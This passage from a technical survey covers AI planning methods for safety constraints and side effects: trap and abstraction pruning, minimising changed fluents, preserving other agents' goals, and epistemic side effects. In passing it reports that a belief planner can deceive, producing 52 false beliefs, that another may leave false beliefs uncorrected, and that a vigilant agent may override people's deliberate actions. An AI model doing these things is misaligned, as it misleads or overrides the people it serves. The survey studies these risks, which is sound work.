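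The lifted compilers produced far smaller problems but did not solve many more of them. One reason is that LAMA grounds every problem it receives, so it does the grounding that the lifted compiler avoided. Some planners never ground, but most of these have limited support for the complex preconditions that the lifted compilers produce. LCC's one-step delay also often slowed planning. Of the 234 tasks that LAMA solved with both lifted compilers, 161 took less time with LiftedTCORE. In one domain about arranging quantum circuits, when the constraints contained "for all" or "there exists", LAMA examined an average of 408,000 states with LCC and 224 with LiftedTCORE.

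The tasks give limited information about safety constraints. Each has one constraint, and only 41 of the 280 constraints are of the "always" type. A program generated the constraints by finding the best plan without any and then looking for a constraint that would rule that plan out. In one puzzle, where robots slide until they hit something, the robot could reach its target in two moves, but it needed at least four when it was forbidden ever to stand on the square below the target. The program seldom found an "always" constraint that made a task harder but still possible.

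Lifted compilers did much worse on the 2021 problems, some of which have hundreds of constraints. In the three 2021 domains where all four compilers could run, TCORE solved 194 problems, the automaton-based compiler 137, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. LAMA often ran out of memory on the lifted versions before it began to search.

A dont-disturb constraint on a thousand files could cause the same problem, since it becomes a thousand "always" constraints. LiftedTCORE would add a thousand conditions to the single action "delete *f*". TCORE would create a thousand delete actions, but add only one condition to each, about its own file. Grounding takes a lot of computation when an action involves many objects, but it is worthwhile when many constraints each affect few actions.

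### Why pruning comes too late

Pruning and TCORE exclude the same forbidden states. Neither detects a permitted state from which every route to the goal passes through a forbidden one.

Suppose the user wants paper.tex off the disk, and every file must remain on the disk or on tape. The tape has room for one more file and can't be erased. The right plan is to back up paper.tex and then delete it from the disk. If the softbot backs up thesis.tex instead, the tape has no room for paper.tex. No file is missing, so the state satisfies the constraint, but the softbot can no longer complete the task safely.

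Such a state is doomed, but it is not an ordinary dead end, because the softbot could still reach the goal by deleting paper.tex and losing it. A program that looks for dead ends without considering the constraint would not detect it.

Pruning discards only the state in which paper.tex is gone, so the planner may keep exploring permitted states from which it can't reach the goal. If the disk holds twenty other files that the softbot can compress or uncompress, there are more than a million such states.

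For a planner that completes its plan before acting, this wastes time but does no harm, because the mistake exists only in the search. It is more serious for an agent like XII, which carries out some steps while it is still planning. If XII has already filled the real tape with thesis.tex, it can't backtrack and must either abandon the goal or break the constraint.

### Traps

Steinmetz and colleagues developed two ways to predict that a state is doomed. One builds on traps, which Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner had introduced in 2016 for finding ordinary dead ends. An ordinary trap is a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action can leave. The new version takes the avoid condition φ into account. A set of states T is a trap for φ if:

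- every goal state in T satisfies φ, and
- every action that leads out of T starts or ends in a state that satisfies φ.

From any state in T, the agent therefore can't reach the goal without making φ true.

In the tape example, let T contain every state in which the tape is full and paper.tex is not on it. In every goal state, paper.tex is off the disk, so in any goal state in T the file is lost and φ holds. No action leads out of T, because the softbot can neither erase the tape nor add to it. T is therefore a trap, and two facts are enough to describe it for all million combinations of the other files.

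A planner can compute traps like this one before it searches. It lists every combination of *k* facts, with *k* = 2 in the example, and adds the avoid condition to the list. It then removes combinations that fail either of these tests:

1. If the goal can hold together with the combination, φ must then be true.
2. Every action possible under the combination must lead to a state covered by the list, unless φ was already true before the action.

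Removing one combination may cause another to fail the second test, so the planner repeats that test until it removes no more. The remaining combinations are traps. The pair "the tape is full" and "paper.tex is on the disk", for example, is removed because paper.tex might be the file on the tape, in which case the softbot can safely delete it from the disk and reach the goal.

The number of combinations grows quickly with *k*, and computing traps with four or more facts usually took too much computation. Deciding whether a combination implies an arbitrary φ is also hard (coNP-complete), so Steinmetz and colleagues convert φ to disjunctive normal form and use simpler tests that may miss some traps. These tests never label a state as doomed when it is not, so they can't cause the planner to lose a valid plan.

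The planner can instead learn traps during the search. If every way out of a group of explored states leads to a state the planner has already discarded, the whole group is doomed. The planner then looks for a few facts about each state that are enough to explain why, and can use them to recognise similar states later. There is no limit on the number of facts, but the planner must fully explore a doomed region before it can learn from it.

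### Abstraction

The other method simplifies the problem by grouping states into blocks. Every path between states corresponds to a path between their blocks. So all states in a block are doomed if every path from that block to the goal passes through a block whose states all satisfy φ.

Grouping can also create paths that do not exist in reality. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example with three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, which all start at 0. The goal is *z* = 1, and the avoid condition is *y* = 1. There are three actions:

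| Action | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |
| a₂ | *y* = 1 | *x* = 1 |
| a₃ | *x* = 1 | *z* = 1 |

The only way to the goal is a₁, a₂, a₃, which passes through a state where *y* = 1, so no plan satisfies the condition. But if the blocks record only *y* and *z*, the first block, with *y* = 0 and *z* = 0, includes a state where *x* = 1, and a₃ leads directly from that state to the goal. The abstraction therefore contains a path to the goal that avoids *y* = 1.

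The planner tests this path from the real initial state and finds that a₃ is not applicable, because *x* = 0. It then splits the first block into one with *x* = 0 and one with *x* = 1. The only action now available from the block containing the initial state is a₁, which leads to a block where *y* = 1 in every state, so the planner has proved from the abstraction that no compliant plan exists.

This process is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In its original form, it splits blocks only when a path is impossible to follow or misses the goal. This detected additional doomed states in almost none of the test domains. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore also split a block when the path enters a state where φ is true. Their "integrated" version checks for this while following the path, and their "detached" version checks every block on the path and deals with φ before following it.

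### How much prediction helps

The tests covered 573 tasks that have a compliant plan and 290 that have none. On the solvable tasks, the planner looked for either any compliant plan or an optimal one. On the others, it had to prove that no compliant plan exists. Each attempt had limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

| Method | Solvable, any plan (of 573) | Solvable, cheapest plan (of 573) | Unsolvable (of 290) |
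|---|---|---|---|
| Added preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Derived predicate | 152 | not supported | 65 |
| Pruning alone | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Pruning and two-fact traps | 279 | 196 | 125 |
| Pruning and three-fact traps | 273 | 194 | 137 |
| Pruning and learned traps, starting from two-fact traps | 279 | 198 | 139 |
| Pruning and integrated abstraction, up to 25,000 blocks | 262 | 184 | 86 |
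| Pruning and detached abstraction, up to 25,000 blocks | 162 | 88 | 100 |

Pruning beat all three compilations by a wide margin. Much of the difference comes from how Fast Downward, the planning system used for the tests, converts long formulas, so better conversion might narrow the gap. The comparison did not include TCORE.

Pruning solved 271 of the solvable tasks. Prediction added at most eight, and the abstractions lowered the total because they took too long to build. Prediction helped much more on unsolvable tasks, where a planner has to rule out every possible plan. In a domain about hiring cave divers, some of whom refuse to work after certain others, pruning proved 7 of 20 tasks unsolvable, while two-fact traps proved all 20 unsolvable. In the rover domain, pruning proved none of the 64 tasks unsolvable, and three-fact traps proved 22.

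A proof that no compliant plan exists is useful for safety. Weld and Etzioni wanted an agent to refuse an order that it could carry out only by doing harm. If the agent runs out of time before finding a plan, it can't tell whether the order is unsafe or just difficult. With a proof, it can tell the user that no plan can achieve the goal without violating the constraint.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how Steinmetz and colleagues built the tasks. Four of the ten domains use road maps with forbidden combinations of roads. A program found a compliant plan, forbade two or three of that plan's connections, and repeated this until the task was unsolvable. Removing the last prohibition produced a solvable version. The avoid condition therefore blocks one route after another, which favours methods that reason about the condition.

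The other six domains are well-known planning benchmarks, with rules that had been part of the actions rewritten as avoid conditions. In a technical appendix, Steinmetz and colleagues give the example that a fridge must not run while its new compressor has loose screws. In that domain and two others, the only states from which the constraint rules out reaching the goal are those that already violate it, so prediction takes time there without helping. Two-fact traps need little enough computation that, when the planner was looking for any plan, it solved at least as many tasks with them as with pruning alone in all ten domains.

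## What can a planner preserve when nobody has listed the conditions?

The constraints described so far protect only what someone has listed. A tape-or-disk rule keeps paper.tex safe, but it does not protect the printer settings or calendar entries that a plan happens to change. A planner can instead treat every change that is not part of the goal as possibly harmful, and look for a plan that causes as few of these changes as possible.

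*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) calls such a change a side effect. The problem comes from AI safety research, where a standard example is a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. A planner that doesn't know which changes matter can be cautious and leave the world as close as possible to how it was.

When the environment also changes for reasons other than the agent's actions, an agent that follows this policy may start to interfere with those changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found this in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In classical planning, only the agent changes anything, so every difference between the first state and the last comes from its own plan.

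### Counting changed fluents

The simplest measure counts fluents. A fluent that was false in the initial state and is true at the end is a side effect unless the goal includes it. A fluent that was true in the initial state and is false at the end is always a side effect. With I for the initial state, G for the goal and sₙ for the last state, the number of side effects is:

|(sₙ \ I) \ G| + |I \ sₙ|

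Klassen and colleagues call a plan fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal leaves fewer fluents changed. A planner would produce roughly this kind of plan if the user placed a soft restore constraint on every fluent, in both directions and with equal weight.

The disk task shows what the count leaves out:

| Plan | Changes the goal did not ask for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| delete paper.tex | paper.tex is no longer on the disk | 1 |
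| delete notes.tex | notes.tex is no longer on the disk | 1 |
| back up paper.tex, then delete it | paper.tex is on tape and no longer on the disk | 2 |

If a planner ranks plans by how few unrequested changes they make, destroying the only copy of paper.tex counts the same as deleting a file that has a backup. Backing up paper.tex before deleting it ranks last, because the backup is another change nobody requested.

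Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones, and suggest giving some fluents more weight. A heavy weight on "paper.tex is on the disk" would steer the planner towards deleting notes.tex. But unless a weight is negative, no choice of weights on single fluents can make the backup worthwhile, because backing up the file and then deleting it changes everything that deletion alone changes, plus one more fluent. The user cares about whether the file is on the disk or on tape, and putting a weight on that combination requires listing the condition.

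### What other agents can still do

Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a side effect is harmful often depends on whom it affects, so they measure how a plan affects what other agents can do afterwards. For example, if a robot finishes its work still holding the household's only screwdriver, this may cause no problem for the robot's own tasks but inconvenience the next person who needs a screwdriver.

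The main example is a grid in which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, its oil cuts the animals off from all three places. But the truck can also clean up to three cells. If it chooses them well, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, although the wood remains out of reach.

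To make this exact, let Ĝ be a goal that some agent *i* might have. Ĝ is achievable by *i* in a state *s* if some sequence of *i*'s own actions leads from *s* to a state where Ĝ holds. A plan that takes the world from s₀ to sₙ has a goal side effect on *i* if:

Ĝ is achievable by *i* in s₀, but not in sₙ

The planner receives a set H of possible goals, each with an agent and a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks, and a goal-preserving plan is one with the lowest possible score. If every weight is 1, the truck's direct route scores 3 and the route with cleaning scores 1.

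The weight on a goal can be the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, in which case a goal-preserving plan is the least likely to interfere with that agent. A weight can also represent how important it is to keep an option open, even one that nobody is likely to use.

An agent may also have a fixed way of pursuing its goal, and a plan can disrupt this even if the goal remains achievable. Klassen and colleagues describe the agent's habits as a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state in some set. A plan has a policy side effect if the policy would have reached the goal before the plan but won't reach it afterwards. In the version with cleaning, the raccoon can still get to the fountain, but not by the path it would have taken. The plan therefore has two policy side effects, one on the raccoon's path and one on the beaver's path to the wood. Any plan that blocks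 a goal also has a policy side effect on every policy that would have reached it.

Goal side effects handle the disk task much better than the count of fluents does. Suppose the user might later want any of the files on the disk, and can fetch files from tape. Deleting paper.tex without a backup blocks one of these goals, while deleting notes.tex or backing up paper.tex before deleting it blocks none. The planner therefore avoids the destructive plan without being given a tape-or-disk rule.

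The planner still needs a list of possible goals. H could in principle contain every goal the agents might have, but the planner has to check each one. Klassen and colleagues wrote the goals for their examples by hand. A user may still find it easier to say what people will want to do than to work out every condition those actions depend on.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning considered the agent's own future abilities. Klassen and colleagues point out that considering only these is not enough when other agents have different abilities. A tall robot can easily get back a pan it puts on a high shelf, but a shorter person can't.

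### Finishing the goal, then paying for the changes

Klassen and colleagues compute these plans by compilation, adapting a method from Keyder and Geffner's *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009). A soft goal is like a PDDL3 preference about the final state. Many researchers had built special planners to choose which soft goals are worth achieving as well as the actions that achieve them. Keyder and Geffner showed that a planner that can minimise the total cost of its actions can already handle soft goals without being extended.

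Their method adds bookkeeping actions to the end of the plan. For each soft goal *p*, it creates a compulsory goal of having dealt with *p*, which the planner can meet with either of two actions. The action "collect *p*" requires *p* to be true and has zero cost. The action "forgo *p*" requires *p* to be false and has a cost equal to the value of *p*. The original actions are available only before an action called "end", and the "collect" and "forgo" actions only after it.

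Let u(*p*) be the value of soft goal *p*. The utility of a plan π is the total value of the soft goals it achieves, minus the cost of its actions. The compiled plan π′ costs as much as π, plus the value of every soft goal that π fails to achieve:

cost(π′) = cost(π) + Σ u(*p*) over the soft goals not achieved = Σ u(*p*) over all soft goals − utility(π)

The utilities of all the soft goals add up to the same total for every plan, so the lowest-cost compiled plan always contains the plan with the highest utility.

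To minimise changed fluents, Klassen and colleagues make it a soft goal for each fluent outside the goal to have its initial value at the end. In the disk task, that gives nine soft goals, one for each fluent except "disk use is below 90%". The compiled problem has these actions:

| Action | When the planner may use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| delete, back up, compress, uncompress | before "end" | 0 |
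| end | once disk use is below 90% | 0 |
| collect *f* | after "end", if *f* has its initial value | 0 |
| forgo *f* | after "end", if *f* has changed | 1 |

One compiled plan is to delete notes.tex, perform "end", forgo "notes.tex is on the disk" and collect the other eight fluents, for a total cost of 1. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, by the same researchers, proves that the lowest cost of any compiled plan equals the smallest number of side effects that any plan for the goal can have.

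The nine bookkeeping actions could come in 362,880 equally good orders, and a planner might waste time exploring them. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix one order in advance by making each action a precondition for the next, and Klassen and colleagues do the same.

Keyder and Geffner tested their compilation method on 180 problems from a 2008 planning competition. An ordinary planner found optimal plans for 78 of the compiled problems, compared with 71 for the winner of the competition's soft-goals track. In another test, on 110 problems that didn't require optimal plans, the planner LAMA found the best or equal best plan for 97 of the compiled problems, while the strongest specialised planner did so for 34.

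Real actions carry no penalty in the version for side effects, so a planner will accept any number of extra steps to keep one more fluent unchanged. This is a poor fit for most agents, which have limited time and fuel.

### Letting the other agents try

For policy side effects, the compiled problem checks whether each agent could still carry out its usual plan, or the rest of it from some later step. Regression gives the condition that must hold for the plan to work from each starting point. If any of these conditions holds when the acting agent's plan ends, the planner can mark the policy as intact without penalty. Otherwise, it incurs a penalty equal to the policy's weight.

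Goal side effects take more work, because the planner has to find out whether an agent can reach its goal by any route at all. The compiled problem therefore includes the other agents' actions. Once the truck reaches the factory, a special action copies the value of every fluent. The planner then takes up the possible goals one by one:

1. It resets the world to the copied state and lets only one agent act.
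2. It looks for actions by which that agent can reach its goal.
3. If it finds them, it marks the goal as preserved for free. If not, it pays the goal's weight.

In the version with cleaning, the compiled plan drives the truck to the factory and cleans three cells along the way. The beaver then walks to the tree. After a reset, the planner takes a penalty of 1 because the beaver can't reach the wood. After another reset, the raccoon walks to the fountain. The animals may not actually make these moves, but their presence in the plan proves that they could. The total penalty is 1, and the planner will choose a different route for the truck only if that would lower the total.

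### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested their methods on the wildlife grid and on nine problems from three standard planning domains. They modified these domains to include several agents: aircraft carrying passengers, robots painting floor tiles, and hoists storing crates. The agents can easily get in each other's way. For instance, no robot can stand on a tile once another has painted it.

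Each column of the table shows the results for one planning method. The lower rows show the totals for the ten problems. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| | Ordinary planning | Fewest changed fluents | Fewest policy side effects | Fewest goal side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife: changed fluents | 17 | 13 | – | – |
| Wildlife: goals blocked, of 3 | 3 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Wildlife: policies defeated, of 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
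| Wildlife: planning time | 0.5 s | 20.2 s | 6.5 s | 38.0 s |
| Ten problems: changed fluents | 77 | 50 | – | – |
| Ten problems: goals blocked, of 27 | 6 | 4 | – | 1 |
| Ten problems: policies defeated, of 52 | 40 | 33 | 11 | – |

Minimising changed fluents did not help the animals. The truck left four fewer fluents changed, but a clean cell counts the same wherever it is, so the planner had no reason to clean the cells that the animals needed. In one of the floor-painting problems, the plan with the fewest changes was more harmful than the ordinary plan, because it changed two fluents and blocked a goal, while the ordinary plan changed six and blocked none.

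The methods that consider other agents did much better, though the evidence on goal side effects is limited because ordinary planning blocked no goals in seven of the ten problems, leaving nothing to improve in those. Klassen and colleagues say it is hard to draw general conclusions about plan quality because so much depends on the domain, particularly how many actions are irreversible and how closely the agents' goals are connected.

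All three methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. Across the ten problems, ordinary planning took about half a second, and minimising goal side effects took between 14 and 97 seconds. Compilation took up to 18 seconds more.

Two further problems added duplicate objects, irrelevant to the task, to one of the storage problems. With three copies of every object, compilation time rose from 0.9 seconds to about 50, and the time to find a plan with the fewest changed fluents rose from 7 seconds to 164. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to protect things nobody has listed, since most objects in a house or on a disk are irrelevant to the current task. Klassen and colleagues attribute part of the compilation time to grounding, which a lifted compiler might avoid.

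They also describe their treatment of the future as "somewhat myopic". The planner tests each goal separately, starting from the same copied state. Suppose a cook uses all but one egg, and each of two roommates may want to make a one-egg omelette. The planner finds no goal side effect because either roommate could make one, but if both want one, only the first to reach the kitchen will get it.

The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the acting agent has finished. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers agents that act at the same time. A supervising process penalises them when their combined actions cause side effects, but completing their tasks still takes priority.

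Protecting some goals can also harm goals that are not in H. The truck might save the beaver's path by spreading its oil across the path of a moose that nobody mentioned. A planner can also use the calculations that help it leave other agents free to restrict them instead. Klassen and colleagues raise both concerns in their ethical statement.

### Balancing disruption against cost

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, return to counting fluents but also take the cost of the plan into account. They define the disruption of a plan as the number of fluents whose values differ between the first state and the last:

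D(π) = |I △ sₙ|

The symbol △ stands for the symmetric difference, the fluents in exactly one of the two sets. Unlike Klassen and colleagues, they also count the changes that the goal requires. This doesn't affect the ranking, because every successful plan must make the same goal fluents true, which adds the same number to each total.

In one example, a truck starts at place C and has to take a green package from C to A and a blue package from B to C. Two plans have the lowest possible cost. In one, the truck collects the blue package first and ends at A, with a disruption of 6. In the other, it delivers the green package first and returns to C, with a disruption of 4. If C is the depot, the user will probably prefer the plan that ends there.

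A user could add "the truck is at C" to the goal. In a larger task, though, the user can't tell in advance which trucks are able to return without making the problem unsolvable. Pozanco and colleagues instead have the planner minimise

cost(π) + ω × D(π)

where the weight ω says how much cost the user will accept to avoid one changed fluent. They offer two compilations, one exact and one approximate.

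The exact version, called lazy, resembles the method for fluent side effects. After achieving the goal, the planner incurs a penalty of ω for each fluent that has changed. Like a restore constraint, the penalty depends only on the state at the end of the plan, so a fluent that the plan disturbs and then restores adds no penalty.

The approximate version, called eager, penalizes each disturbance as it happens. It adds ω to an action's cost for each initially true fluent that the action deletes and each initially false fluent that it adds. Since the initial state never changes, the planner can compute these penalties before searching and needs no bookkeeping actions.

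The two versions can give different totals. Pozanco and colleagues use a problem with four fluents, A, B, C and D, in which A and B are true at the start and the goal is D. The plan has two actions:

| Action | Requires | Deletes | Adds | Eager count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | A | A, B | C | 3, for losing A and B and gaining C |
| a₂ | C | A | B, D | 2, for deleting A again and gaining D |

At the end, B, C and D are true. A is no longer true, C and D are new, and B has been restored, so the true disruption is 3. The eager count is 5 because it also includes the loss of B, which a₂ repairs, and counts A twice, since a₂ lists A as a deletion even though A is already false.

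Because of this inaccuracy, an eager planner has no reason to clean up a mess it has made. Suppose the softbot uncompresses the mail file to print it. The eager version adds ω to the cost of uncompressing the file, which discourages the planner from doing so unnecessarily. Compressing the file again doesn't remove ω and adds a cost of its own, so the lowest-cost plan leaves the file uncompressed. In the lazy version, compressing the file again does remove ω, so the planner will do it if ω is large enough.

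The eager version is faster. Pozanco and colleagues ran both versions on 1,847 tasks from 66 standard domains, requiring an optimal plan within 30 minutes. Without the new objective, the planner solved 948 of them.

| | ω = 0.001 | ω = 1 | ω = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, eager | 884 | 893 | 863 |
| Tasks solved, lazy | 138 | 123 | 123 |
| Eager plan less disruptive than the ordinary one | 109 of 869 | 120 of 867 | 154 of 828 |
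| Lazy plan less disruptive than the ordinary one | 14 of 138 | 43 of 123 | 46 of 123 |

More than half of the 123 tasks that the lazy version solved at weight 1 came from two domains. On tasks that every version could solve, it took between ten and a hundred thousand times as long as ordinary planning. It has difficulty because it applies the penalties only after the planner has reached the goal, so the search has little to guide it towards less disruptive plans.

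In most tasks, the lowest-cost plan was already about as undisruptive as any the compilations found. Miscounting led the eager version to a more disruptive plan than the ordinary one in 11 of 867 tasks at weight 1, but this never happened with the lazy version.

Where there was a choice, reducing disruption could noticeably raise the plan's cost. In one satellite-pointing task, the ordinary plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight fluents. The lazy version with the highest weight found a plan that changed only three but had a cost of 12. Some other versions reduced the disruption without raising the cost.

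These results don't show that side effects are rare in practice. Most fluents in the standard domains matter to the task, so plans have little else to disturb. An ordinary planner that minimises cost also tends to use few actions, which limits the number of changes.

### Changing what people know

A plan can cause trouble by changing what other agents know or believe, even if it doesn't break anything or put it out of reach. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) considers such changes. If someone eats the chocolate cake in the fridge without telling you, you still expect to have it after dinner. If someone changes your password, you no longer know how to get into your account.

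*Epistemic Side Effects* distinguishes false beliefs from ignorance, and adds that even a true belief can do harm. In its example, which is set during a pandemic, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. If his virtual assistant corrects only the first mistake, he may go there and catch the disease. McIlraith (2023), in a talk of the same name, describes a driver whose passenger says to turn right. The driver may assume that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and hit one. She argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because nobody can directly observe another person's beliefs to see that something has gone wrong.

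To show that a machine can avoid some of these effects, Klassen and colleagues trained a simulated kitchen robot by reinforcement learning. The robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, and cooks a meal. A person then comes in to do something else, without having seen what the robot did, and can't see into closed cupboards. On finishing, the robot receives an extra reward proportional to

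E[V(*h*, *s*)]

where *s* is the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen, *h* is what the person has observed, and V is how well the person can expect to do from there. E stands for an average over the things the person might want, since the robot doesn't know which it is. The history *h* is needed because people act on what they have seen, which may differ from what is true.

Klassen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored the person and one that assumed the person could see everything. The figures show the extra penalty to the person, where each wasted step costs 1:

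| Situation | Ignores the person | Assumes the person sees everything | Considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes and looks in only one cupboard | never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet, and a sign says so | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

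The robot that ignored the person put everything in the corner cupboard, because that was quickest. The robot that assumed the person could see everything put it all in the cupboard on the right, which would have been closer for somebody who knew where to look. Only the third robot put each item back where the person expected it, which lost it four points. It also walked round the sign instead of knocking it over, and closed the cupboard so that the person wouldn't find the food and eat it.

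The example of the person who looks in only one cupboard also shows a limit of goal side effects. The dishes are still in the kitchen and some sequence of actions would reach them, so the goal counts as achievable even if the person doesn't know that sequence. There is a policy side effect, however, because the person's usual way of finding the dishes no longer works.

In all five situations, the robot could protect the person by leaving the kitchen as it was. An agent that restores every physical fact usually also keeps people's existing beliefs about those facts true. Restoring facts doesn't help when the goal requires a change. If the softbot's task is to change a password, restoring the old one would undo the task, so the only remedy is to tell the user the new one.

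The kitchen experiments are small, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand. The robot also has no explicit record of what the person believes. It avoids creating a false belief only when that belief would lower the person's expected reward.

A planner can represent beliefs directly by using a fluent such as "Bob believes that the dishes are in the corner cupboard". Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, turn such fluents into soft goals. An existing compiler translates a planning problem about beliefs into an ordinary one, and the method of Keyder and Geffner then converts the soft goals into costs. The planner works from one agent's point of view, so it considers what that agent believes about Bob's beliefs. The experiments cover four kinds of preference about a statement:

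- **Truth:** Bob believes the statement, and it is true.
- **Misconception:** Bob believes the statement, and it is false.
- **Oblivious:** Bob doesn't believe that the statement is false.
- **Conscious:** Bob believes the statement, whether or not it is true.

A user could ask for as many true beliefs as possible among everyone in the building, without saying who should know what. The tests used worlds in which agents move around and announce secrets, truthfully or not. In a small problem with three other agents, the planner needed five steps to achieve just the goal. When preferences for true beliefs were added, it found a six-step plan that satisfied two of the six preferences. No plan could satisfy more than three, because nobody can hold a true belief in both a statement and its opposite. In a problem with eight other agents, the planner satisfied 37 of 128 preferences after a 30-second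 search, and a longer search showed that more could be satisfied.

These tests included only simple beliefs. Adding beliefs about beliefs, such as "Alice believes that Bob believes that the cake is gone", greatly increases the number of fluents. Klassen and colleagues expect that many useful preferences will need only one or two levels. The method also works for deception. In one problem, when the preference was for misconceptions, the planner found a plan that produced 52 false beliefs, out of at most 64.

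The agent can also plan what to say. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a planner that tracks a person's false beliefs and adds actions in which the person asks about a fact or the robot reports it. The planner tries to minimize communication, so it may leave false beliefs uncorrected if it classifies them as irrelevant. For example, the robot might not mention that the utensils have moved if this doesn't affect its task, even though the next person who cooks will need to know.

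### When the model has no fluent for the vase

Like the listed constraints, these methods can't protect anything the planner's model leaves out. If no fluent represents whether the vase is intact, breaking it doesn't increase the count of changed fluents, and the planner can't protect the goal of putting flowers in it either.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise discuss this limitation in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022). People who build a planning model by hand usually write it together with the goal, for a particular task, and include little that the task doesn't require. If the goal mentions everything in the model, the planner can detect few side effects, even if its plan causes many in the real world.

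Models learned from data could make this better or worse. A large general-purpose model might include the vase, so the planner could protect it even if the user never thought of it. But users would know less about the model. They may not know which fluents it contains, or may misunderstand what a learned fluent such as "small" refers to. They may also expect the planner to have the common sense of a human assistant.

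Recent methods for learning planning models tend to leave out the fluents that this kind of protection needs. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), an AI model proposes concepts that a robot could use for planning, and the system keeps the set that best helps a planner reproduce successful demonstrations with little computation. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) similarly selects the concepts "most valuable for planning". A fluent that records whether a vase is intact doesn't help a robot reach the kitchen, so neither criterion favors keeping it. Klassen and colleagues urge researchers to learn more of an action's effects than any one task requires.

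The number of changes depends on how the fluents divide up the world as well as on how many there are, so having enough fluents is not sufficient. David Miller raised a version of this problem in 1974 against attempts to measure how close a theory is to the truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness. His argument applies equally to counting side effects.

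Suppose a greenhouse has a heater, a lamp and a fan, all switched on. One model has a fluent for each device. Another has a fluent for the heater, one for "the lamp matches the heater" and one for "the fan matches the heater", where two devices match if both are on or both are off. Each model can describe all eight possible states, and anyone can translate between them. But they disagree about which plan changes more:

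| Plan | Changes in the first model | Changes in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| switch off the heater | 1 | 3 |
| switch off all three devices | 3 | 1 |

A planner that minimises changed fluents will prefer switching off only the heater under the first model, and switching off everything under the second. Logic alone can't rule out the second model, however contrived it looks, because each model's fluents can be defined just as easily in terms of the other's. Some philosophers reply that some properties are natural divisions of the world and others are not. A person designing a greenhouse model can use a more practical test and ask whether the change would affect the plants or be noticed by the gardener.

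Goal side effects avoid this problem. Whether the beaver can reach the tree depends on the possible states and the actions that connect them, and renaming the fluents changes neither. The result still depends on which goals are in H and their weights, and it can't reflect distinctions the model leaves out.

When the model leaves something out, a person may be able to supply it. Klassen and colleagues describe one earlier system that asks users which features of the world it may safely change, and another that offers users several plans to choose from. The questions can only cover features in the model, but someone choosing between plans may notice that one of them takes the robot through the narrow hallway where the vase stands, and pick another.

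## How can conditions be kept when the agent is not the only cause of change?

On a shared disk, other people create, open and delete files while the softbot works. Classical planning leaves out other people's actions. The 1994 definitions give the wrong result when those actions are included, because the definitions compare states, and a state doesn't record who produced it. Suppose the mail file is compressed when the softbot receives its goal, and a colleague, Sam, uncompresses it to look for a message. The constraint restore(compressed(*f*)) requires the file to be compressed at the end, so a softbot that follows it will compress the file again, perhaps while Sam is still reading.

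The formula for dont-disturb has a similar fault. If Sam deletes paper.tex while the softbot is printing a page, the formula counts the softbot's plan as unsafe. The rule as stated in words, that none of the agent's own actions may make the condition false, works better here, although the formula worked better for scratch files.

But the rule, as stated in words, permits two steps that together lose a file. For example, the softbot might delete notes.tex from the disk because there is a copy on tape, and Sam might erase the tape a week later. The softbot followed the rule because a copy still existed when it deleted the file, and the rule never applied to Sam.

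### Making the agent responsible for other people

Asimov's law covers harm through inaction as well. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant when it prevents a person from harming herself, and they point out that computers already do this in a primitive way when they ask whether the user really wants to delete all her files. To get more than a warning message, they suggest giving each constraint an extra argument that names the people or programs it covers:

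| Constraint | What it asks of the agent |
|---|---|
| dont-disturb(self, C) | never make C false |
| restore(Sam, C) | clean up after Sam |
| dont-disturb(everyone, C) | try to stop anyone from making C false |

They then question their own suggestion, because the agent has no representation of other people's goals and its tidying may undo something a person did on purpose. For example, Sam may want the mail file left uncompressed for the afternoon. A list of Sam's possible goals, like the one a planner uses to find goal-preserving plans, would help.

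The agent would not know from this when Sam has finished. Restore constraints apply after the last step of the softbot's own plan, but nothing marks the end of Sam's work. A ten-minute pause could mean that Sam has gone home or is just getting coffee.

Monitoring also has no clear stopping point, because Sam could do something dangerous at any moment. Weld and Etzioni conjecture that users would find vigilance "extremely annoying".

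### Standing goals

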